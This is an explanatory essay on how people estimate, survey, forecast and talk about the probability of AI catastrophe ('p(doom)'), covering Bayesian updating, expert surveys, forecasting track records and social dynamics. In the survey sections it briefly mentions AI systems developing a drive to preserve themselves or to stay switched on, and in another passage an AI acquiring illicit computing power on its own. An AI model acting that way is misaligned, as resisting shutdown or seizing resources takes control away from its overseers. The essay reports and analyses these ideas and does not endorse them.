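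Suppose Carol starts with a 1% probability of AI catastrophe and Dan with 90%. Each year brings evidence that is 1.1 times as probable if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. After ten years the combined ratio is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Multiplying each person's odds by this ratio raises Carol's probability to about 2.6% and Dan's to about 96%. The table compares this with a single observation with a ratio of 1,000, such as astronomers might make while tracking an asteroid.

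| | Starting probability | After ten years at a ratio of 1.1 | After one observation at a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 1% | 2.6% | 91% |
| Dan | 90% | 96% | 99.99% |

After ten years, Carol and Dan are slightly further apart in percentage points than when they started. At that rate, they would need about 72 years to gather as much evidence as the one observation provides.

They may not even agree on whether a piece of evidence raises or lowers the risk. Suppose a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. Dan may see a dangerous ability and double his odds of doom, which raises his probability to 95%. Carol may think that programmers can now repair the flaws and halve her odds, which lowers her probability to 0.5%. More news of this kind would move their estimates further apart, although each is applying Bayes's theorem correctly.

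The author also objects to definitions of doom such as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. To confirm that a loss is permanent, someone would have to watch the whole future. Any test that people can apply must stop at some point, so it will classify some futures wrongly. The problem is much smaller for extinction, since nobody would be left to recover.

A reader answered with a story about a planet that has never suffered a meteor impact, whose inhabitants see an object the size of the Moon heading towards them. They have no past cases to consult, but they know enough physics to see that they are in danger. The reader thinks people are in a similar position with AI, because they already know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics. People who argue about doom appeal to theories of how the world works that others can test against everyday facts. An ideal reasoner with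 unlimited patience could therefore work out who was right from what people already know.

The author replied that the meteor would be a new event with a familiar cause, because the inhabitants would have seen gravity act on other objects. With AI, the cause itself is disputed. Even a vast amount of information can't help settle the dispute if both worldviews predict all of it equally well, and more thinking can't create the missing evidence.

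This is correct if the ratio is close to 1, but the author only assumes that it is. Different worldviews about AI do imply different predictions about existing systems, which is why Barnett and colleagues could argue with Yudkowsky and Soares over how language models behave. Three independent observations with a ratio of 10 each would change Carol's and Dan's estimates as much as the asteroid observation does. But they have no agreed ratio for any such observation, because the ratio depends on which rival theory each of them has in mind.

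One proposed remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance how much a given observation should change their estimates. They would choose an event that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power on its own, and agree that seeing it would raise everyone's estimate. Until they do, a p(doom) mostly reflects the worldview a person started with.

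### Changes of mind that people can foresee

Some mistakes in an estimate can be found before the outcome is known. Carlsmith points out that a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In an example from 2023, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, will be "scary smart". They would put doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so their p(doom) should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. It will probably rise, but the 80% chance of an 8-point rise is balanced by the 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

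This limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Suppose a person whose estimate is 10% thinks there is a 60% chance that it will one day be 20%. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 0.6 × 20%, or 12%, so their estimate should be at least 12% now. With an estimate of 10%, they can give themselves at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 20%. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will ever grow to *x* times its present size.

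The rule limits how much people with extreme estimates can expect to change their minds. Thorstad once put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. A person with that estimate can allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that future evidence will raise it to 0.2%. Someone who thinks a scientific journal is fairly likely to publish a good case for doom, and expects to start worrying if it does, can't consistently hold such a low estimate now. Similarly, a person who is 99.99% sure of doom can allow at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

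Carlsmith's estimate failed the test. The original 5% included a 65% chance that people would build the relevant systems by 2070, so it implied about 92% confidence that humanity would be fine if they did. Carlsmith then tried to imagine facing machines much better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and expected to be far more than 8% worried. Soon afterwards, Carlsmith more than doubled the estimate. Under the rule, that should have been at most 50% likely. Carlsmith thinks it is better to admit the mistake than to keep a new estimate low just to be consistent.

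Frequent swings in an estimate are also suspicious. Carlsmith reports feeling much more worried on some days than on others. A reader calculated that someone with consistent beliefs and an estimate of 20% should see less than a 0.5% chance of that estimate rising to 30% and falling back to 20% ten times in a row. If someone's p(doom) regularly does this, it probably reflects their mood or the last argument they heard.

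A consistent estimate can still be wrong. Carol and Dan both follow the rule, but at least one of them is badly mistaken about AI.

### What AI researchers answer

Surveys provide some evidence about where these worldviews come from. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked or published in machine learning and received 111 responses. Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four short texts, which Field assigned at random. Three were warnings about technological dangers, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI.

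The answers formed two clusters. One group of experts saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, thought the catastrophic risks were exaggerated and wanted advanced AI sooner. The other expected capable systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Still, 77% of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought such risks were overstated.

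Experts in the first cluster tended to know less about AI safety. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among participants who knew about scalable oversight (methods of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

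Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they don't know the research. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit the reverse, that people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers. The link is also weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The texts participants read had no statistically significant effect, which is some evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. But the texts were short, and only 87 people, divided among four texts, reached the last part of the survey. Only about ten participants were safety researchers, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

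AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in October 2023, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had all recently published at leading AI venues. Everyone who reached the relevant page estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each researcher also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

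| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

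The third row should not be higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. The gap between 47% and 51% is also small enough to be due to chance. The median doubles because many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can change the median a lot.

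Other changes in wording had larger effects. The mean probability was 16.2% when researchers considered AI-caused extinction or disempowerment on its own, but 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Researchers' answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 34 years when they gave the probability that it would exist by certain years, but within 17 years when they named the year in which the chance would reach 50%. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing all tasks, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2116 when they asked about all occupations, which should be nearly the same thing.

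Critics think the survey's questions suggest danger. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read them, decided that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective and declined to take part. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of such machines. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI didn't produce the result. But people who have never thought about a question are also the most likely to answer 5% because it sounds modest, as Ed did.

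Some respondents may have meant a much smaller number, as the experiment with "1 in X" suggests. AI Impacts replies that a person who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would probably write 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave answers well above 5%. It concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that nobody knows how the 5% divides between extinction and disempowerment. It defends the survey more narrowly, as showing that many AI researchers are worried, when people used to say that none were.

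The 2023 answers are also old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result is a policy preference, so it can't be used to update the 5%.

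An estimate can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the AI Impacts question about AI advances. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range. This result is hard to compare directly with the AI Impacts survey because people who attend a talk on existential risk are not typical, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

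Estimates can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of their panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of the scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected its report after readers objected. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for the next decade, but Shendruk, in criticising it, restated it as the chance that AI would destroy humanity by 2030.

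## What the forecasting record shows

Nobody can yet check a p(doom) against the outcome. But many people who worry about AI, and many who don't, have also forecast test scores, company revenues and technical milestones. Enough of those forecasts have reached their deadlines for others to grade them.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it equals

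(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecaster's probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. A person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. The rule gives people no reason to misstate what they think. Someone whose credence is 20% expects an average score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16, if they say 20%. If they say 0% instead, they expect 0.20.

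In 2022, a group of superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and a group of experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the superforecasters' squared error is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is about 0.84.

Those are terrible scores, but one question can't show that anyone is badly calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them will happen. Someone who correctly gave 2.3% to each of 38 unrelated events would have a 59% chance of seeing at least one of them happen. The gold medal is useful but far from decisive evidence for the experts' 8.6% over the 2.3% forecast, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.7.

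### The 2022 tournament

Both figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the tournament's median estimates of the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

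AI progressed much faster than participants expected. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

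The four results are related, because a better language model tends to do better on every test. If they were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If a single cause lay behind all of them, the chance could be as high as the smallest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The participants may therefore have made one large mistake about AI rather than four separate ones.

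Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' greater accuracy may partly reflect the enthusiasm that specialists often have for their own field.

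Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these algorithms.

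The median answer was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, because some people's overestimates offset others' underestimates. There is weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Taking the median also can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as the one most participants made about the Olympiad.

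The institute had wanted to know whether accuracy on short-range questions could show whose views on extinction to trust. But the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People therefore can't cite the superforecasters' good record to defend 0.38%, or the experts' better results on AI to defend 3%. A link may still exist that these questions failed to reveal because they were too few or too easy to answer with a simple trend line.

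### Forecasting a year ahead

Early in 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey that collected forecasts from 421 people about how the year would end. Epoch AI, a research group, helped to analyse the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
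| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

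The benchmark forecasts were good. They were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, and 13 and 20 points too low for OSWorld and Cybench. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%, and the organisers updated the survey's starting figures several weeks after it opened, so some respondents had extra help. The results still depended on a year of research that nobody had done yet, and the forecasts were much better than assuming no change. This counts against Deutsch's claim that nobody can attach meaningful numbers to such outcomes.

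On Cybench, some respondents hadn't looked at the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost a factor of two after only a year. This was partly because it started from OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, while the combined rate was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, and it grew nearly fivefold. Epoch AI thinks people forecast benchmarks better than effects on the wider world partly because they have better data on benchmarks.

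Three questions closer to the subject of catastrophe concerned OpenAI's ratings of how far its models could help with cyberattacks, help people make weapons of mass destruction, and act without human control. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cyber rating would rise during 2025, 30% for the weapons rating and 65% for the autonomy rating. All three rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the group, and a company's rating of its own model is only indirect evidence of danger. Still, respondents did noticeably worse here than on questions about test scores. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training in biology.

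This group was much more worried than the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030, and their forecasts for 2025 were about as accurate as those of the people who expected the machines later. Accuracy about 2025 is therefore weak evidence of which group has the better view of 2035.

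The organisers have collected similar forecasts for 2026, including how far AI will speed up research, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. Final scores won't be possible until the year ends.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and regularly surveys its members, who include more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Among other things, they forecast the time horizon of AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed,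 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows that panellists, on average, raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. They used a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 11% of participants lowered their rating by more than a full level.

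The panel's long-range forecasts remain cautious. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Here AGI means an affordable system that outperforms about 90% of professionals at nearly all economically useful office work. If it arrives, the median date is 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists disagree widely. The institute hopes to find out who was most accurate and then see what those people believe about other topics.

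Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest's 2025 survey, made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. In each of five subjects, Cotra chose one task that seemed about 80% likely and a harder one that seemed about 20% likely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad. Cotra thought it had also, in spirit, done one of the harder ones, writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. AI agents had proved new results, but perhaps couldn't explain them well enough to publish. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still well out of reach.

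A calibrated forecaster would expect four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones to be done by December, so the August count is compatible with good calibration. It seemed to Cotra that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra's median forecast was that the time horizon at a 50% success rate would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of 2026, but by early March this already seemed too conservative.

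Because Cotra gave probabilities, other people can check them for calibration. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, but they can't be checked for calibration because they didn't include probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each prediction had a one-in-four chance of coming true, and poor if each was almost certain.

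AI progress in early 2026 was faster than several well-informed people had expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes raising expectations after two unexpectedly strong models, then seeing the next model exceed those too. By Carlsmith's rule, anyone who can foresee that their forecasts will keep rising should raise them immediately. But such a pattern is easier to see afterwards, and only a year earlier the best-known forecast of rapid progress had predicted faster progress than was occurring.

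### AI 2027

That forecast came from Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates computer programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Although the title names a year, they described the scenario as one of many possible futures, and in November 2025 they added a note saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

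A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and smaller chances in each of many later years. Their most likely year is 2027, but they think there is an 80% chance it will arrive in some other year and a 55% chance it will arrive after 2029.

The scenario contains figures, so the AI Futures Project could grade its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measured progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The 65% depends on how the results were combined. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given 75%, but seven concerned computing power and the group didn't want that subject to dominate. The group also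 admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. Time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace on a correct one.

Other people's grades depend just as much on judgement. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) lists 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Excluding the 22 it classes as still emerging or not yet testable raises the figure to 27 of 31 (87%).

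The authors moved their dates later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace and acknowledged some misses, such as China apparently not having merged its AI projects as the scenario described. One of the authors, Brendan Halstead, thought their model was too confident and put the chance of automated programming by January 2030 at 60%, rather than the model's 70%.

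Three months later they made a much bigger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

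These revisions count against the claim that AI-risk reasoning assumes a predictable future, since people who thought they could foresee the course of AI with near certainty would have little reason to change their dates every few months. But they don't yet show that the scenario was right, because its most dramatic events are set in 2027 and later. The authors grade the scenario by checking whether events are roughly following it, estimating how fast, and then moving their dates to match. This works well if AI is early or late on the path they described, but is less useful for discovering that AI is on a different path.

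### Judging forecasters by their past

Kokotajlo had already written a successful forecast, the 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that a reader who didn't notice the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he is not an independent judge.

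Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which predicted AGI by 2027, has a more mixed record. Aschenbrenner expected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, and the total was heading for $650–700 billion. But he also expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and *How did Leopold do* found that the best figure that spring was about $60 billion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) instead identifies the prediction that freely available models would fall far behind as the clearest miss. It rates three of eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, and four as undecided.

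The investment figures come from *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026). In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist, attended an effective altruism conference and wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping the poor. He now thinks he was wrong. People he met at the conference went on to build important parts of AI safety research, while the mainstream institutions he had trusted failed to see what was coming. He has since taken a job with a funder of AI safety work, and he now seriously considers this community's predictions, even when they sound strange.

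According to Matthews, this community was right that AI might improve quickly and matter enormously. He adds that its members disagreed then, and still disagree, about how dangerous AI is. Their success is therefore a reason to take the subject seriously, but it doesn't favour a p(doom) of 5% over one of 50%. Matthews also picked out this community after it had turned out to be right. Other groups, including the Extropians, whom he mentions, have reasoned about future technology in much the same way and done badly.

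A critic of Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from a different selection of cases. After reading old papers and mailing lists, the critic concluded that a dramatic and apparently overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. As a young man, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade. Later he was very confident that AI would suddenly leap to superintelligence, though the critic says the arguments for this had significant gaps at the time. The critic admits to cherry-picking the examples. They suggest a tendency to overconfidence, but we can't calculate an error rate from them, any more than we can calculate a success rate from the people Matthews met.

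Yudkowsky's defenders reply that anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, and that many people have clean records only because they never said anything bold. He took the dangers of AI seriously long before most researchers did, which is a good reason to study his arguments. But being early doesn't make someone well calibrated, and an estimate of 99.5% requires very good calibration. One person who thinks Yudkowsky was for years the best guide to AI risk still advises readers to move towards his view without adopting his numbers.

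The difference between high probability estimates can matter a lot. Suppose someone wants to fund work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic. The work keeps half its value if they think there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone anyway, but only 1/200 of its value if they think the chance is 99.5%.

### From AI progress to extinction

Forecasters have shown that they can predict some well-measured AI trends about a year ahead. Their forecasts were too low for the Mathematical Olympiad and revenue, and too high for climate technology and public concern. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts from *AI 2027* and the AI Digest's respondents were both too high, while the respondents' forecasts for Cybench were too low. So there is no standard correction, up or down, to apply to a p(doom).

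Faster progress affects only part of the argument for AI risk. The first step in Carlsmith's original estimate was a 65% chance that people would be able to build highly capable, planning AI systems by 2070. Someone who now considers that step certain and leaves the other five unchanged would raise the final figure from 5.1% to 7.9%. No forecast with a known outcome directly tests the remaining steps, which concern whether such systems will seek power and whether people can stop them.

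More of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Once these questions resolve, researchers will be able to check whether people who forecast well over about eight years hold distinctive views on extinction. The tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2030 were mostly so low that humanity's survival to that date will provide little evidence about which were more accurate.

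The same problem affects the estimates for 2100. If humanity survives until then, the superforecasters' 0.38% will have a Brier score of about 0.00001 and the AI experts' 3% will have a score of 0.0009. That difference is less than a hundredth of the difference between the two groups' scores for their Mathematical Olympiad forecasts.

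## What stating a probability of doom does among people

Nobody can yet score a p(doom) for accuracy, but people keep stating theirs, and critics suspect they do it for other reasons. Stating a p(doom) can show that the speaker belongs to a group, sort people into camps, make a warning sound precise, or change the chance of the outcome being predicted. A speaker can do any of these things sincerely, just as a witness who says "I saw him do it" reports a belief and also helps to convict someone. But social rewards can influence which number people choose. Scott Alexander, for example, admitted that he might be attached to a number "with socially useful properties".

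### Groups and camps

In *The doom scale*, Levin describes a house party in a San Francisco mansion whose ten residents all worked in tech. Soon after Levin joined a conversation, someone asked, "So what's your p-doom?" Levin had spent almost a year at an AI start-up and had often heard the question used as a casual opening. A guest who understands the question and has an answer ready shows that they belong. Their number also indicates their views on AI. According to Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023), a high number means you're a "doomer" who thinks AI is developing too fast and recklessly.

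Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own estimates are among the highest, dislikes the habit of stating a p(doom). In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he recalls that people at parties used to exchange made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and that he tried to stop them. Just as they seemed to be listening, they began exchanging p(doom) estimates instead, which he thinks fill the same psychological role.

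The evidence that the wish to belong changes anyone's estimate is only anecdotal. One forecaster finds it suspicious that people often become more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many safety researchers live. They may be giving in to social pressure, or they may be learning from people who know the subject well. A sceptic who argues with the same community says it has largely ignored his arguments, but says he hasn't felt strong pressure to agree. A better test would compare people's anonymous estimates with those they give in front of colleagues.

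People also use the number to decide whom to listen to. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, an essay by someone whose own estimate is about 80%, argues that an AI company employee who answers less than 1% probably doesn't know the arguments, and that if the employee answers 80%, the conversation can move on to what they should do about it.

A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* dislikes sorting people by their estimates, because those with high estimates say that those with low ones should be ignored, and vice versa. The commenter calls the result evaporative cooling, since a group becomes more extreme as its moderates leave, much as a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. Suppose five people who meet to discuss AI have estimates of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%, an average of 33%. If the two with the lowest estimates stop coming because nobody takes them seriously, the average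 rises to 53%, although nobody has changed their mind.

AI experts do divide into camps, but stating p(doom) may not have created them. Field found two clusters of experts by asking how far they agreed with statements about AI, not by asking for a probability. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, and industry professionals averaged 3.57. Field also notes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults, though people could use these labels without anyone stating a probability.

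### How an audience hears a number

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares p(doom) with the mortality figures of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation. The Cosmos Institute thinks many people mistake a p(doom) for the same kind of figure. When the chief global strategist of a large investment research firm told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by mid-century, the strategist was expressing personal confidence. The Cosmos Institute says the average viewer would understandably have heard a measurement of the danger.

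In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that people tend to trust a risk with a number attached more than one described in words, because probabilities usually come from some grounded method. Cosmos Institute adds that speakers can call the number a rough heuristic when someone challenges it, then use it in calculations about how to spend money. Speakers also face no penalty for a mistaken p(doom), whereas a bookmaker who sets the wrong odds or an insurer who charges too little loses money.

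Listeners can learn something about the world from such a number, contrary to the Cosmos Institute's conclusion. A patient whose doctor is 80% sure that a lump is harmless learns something, because the doctor has examined the lump and seen many others. A viewer who hears 50/50 from an investment strategist should ask what comparable experience the estimate is based on.

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King worries that numbers instead put people off. King argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that when they hear one attached to a claim that is also strange, they reject both. Numbers could impress some audiences and put off others, but neither King nor the Cosmos Institute measures how often either happens.

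The survey at Harvard in March 2026 comes closest to a measurement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the estimates 89 people gave before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The median estimate afterwards was 70%, and people were more confident in their answers than before.

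Newcomers can evidently change their estimates a lot at a single event. But they heard arguments as well as numbers, and there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the numbers contributed. Soares co-wrote the book and the study. Researchers could isolate the effect of stating a number by giving two randomly chosen groups the same warning, with "10%" in one version and "a serious chance" in the other.

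### The deference loop

People who know little about AI often start from the estimates of people who know more. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion found the arguments of well-informed, very worried people persuasive, but settled on a probability of doom near 5% after adjusting downward in case those people were misleading one another. The participant also pointed out that if insiders know outsiders will discount their estimates, they have a reason to state higher ones.

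Suppose insiders believe the risk is 20%, and outsiders halve any number they hear. If an insider honestly says 20%, outsiders believe 10%. An insider who wants them to believe 20% has to say 40%. If outsiders notice the exaggeration and start dividing by four, they return to 10%, and the insider has to say 80%. If they then start dividing by eight, the insider would have to say 160%, so the escalation has to stop. By then, outsiders can learn little from the stated number about what insiders believe.

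People report the first half of this loop. Besides the participant near 5%, the researcher Ajeya Cotra has said that she now defers heavily to engineers with more hands-on experience about when advanced AI will arrive. The second half, in which insiders raise their numbers in response, is only a proposal, and another participant replied that the incentive could exist but that they didn't see it at work. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* observes that estimates tended to rise after many people had dismissed the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else. Insiders may have wanted a more persuasive number, but the commenter acknowledges that AI was also improving quickly.

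Insiders can also have a reason to understate their estimates. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1–10%. One critic believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have put the risk of a similar outcome above 10%, and complained that effective altruists habitually chose low figures to avoid sounding alarmist. Someone else doubted the 80% figure and offered to bet against it. If some insiders exaggerate the danger and others understate it, an outsider can't correct for both by applying the same reduction to every estimate.

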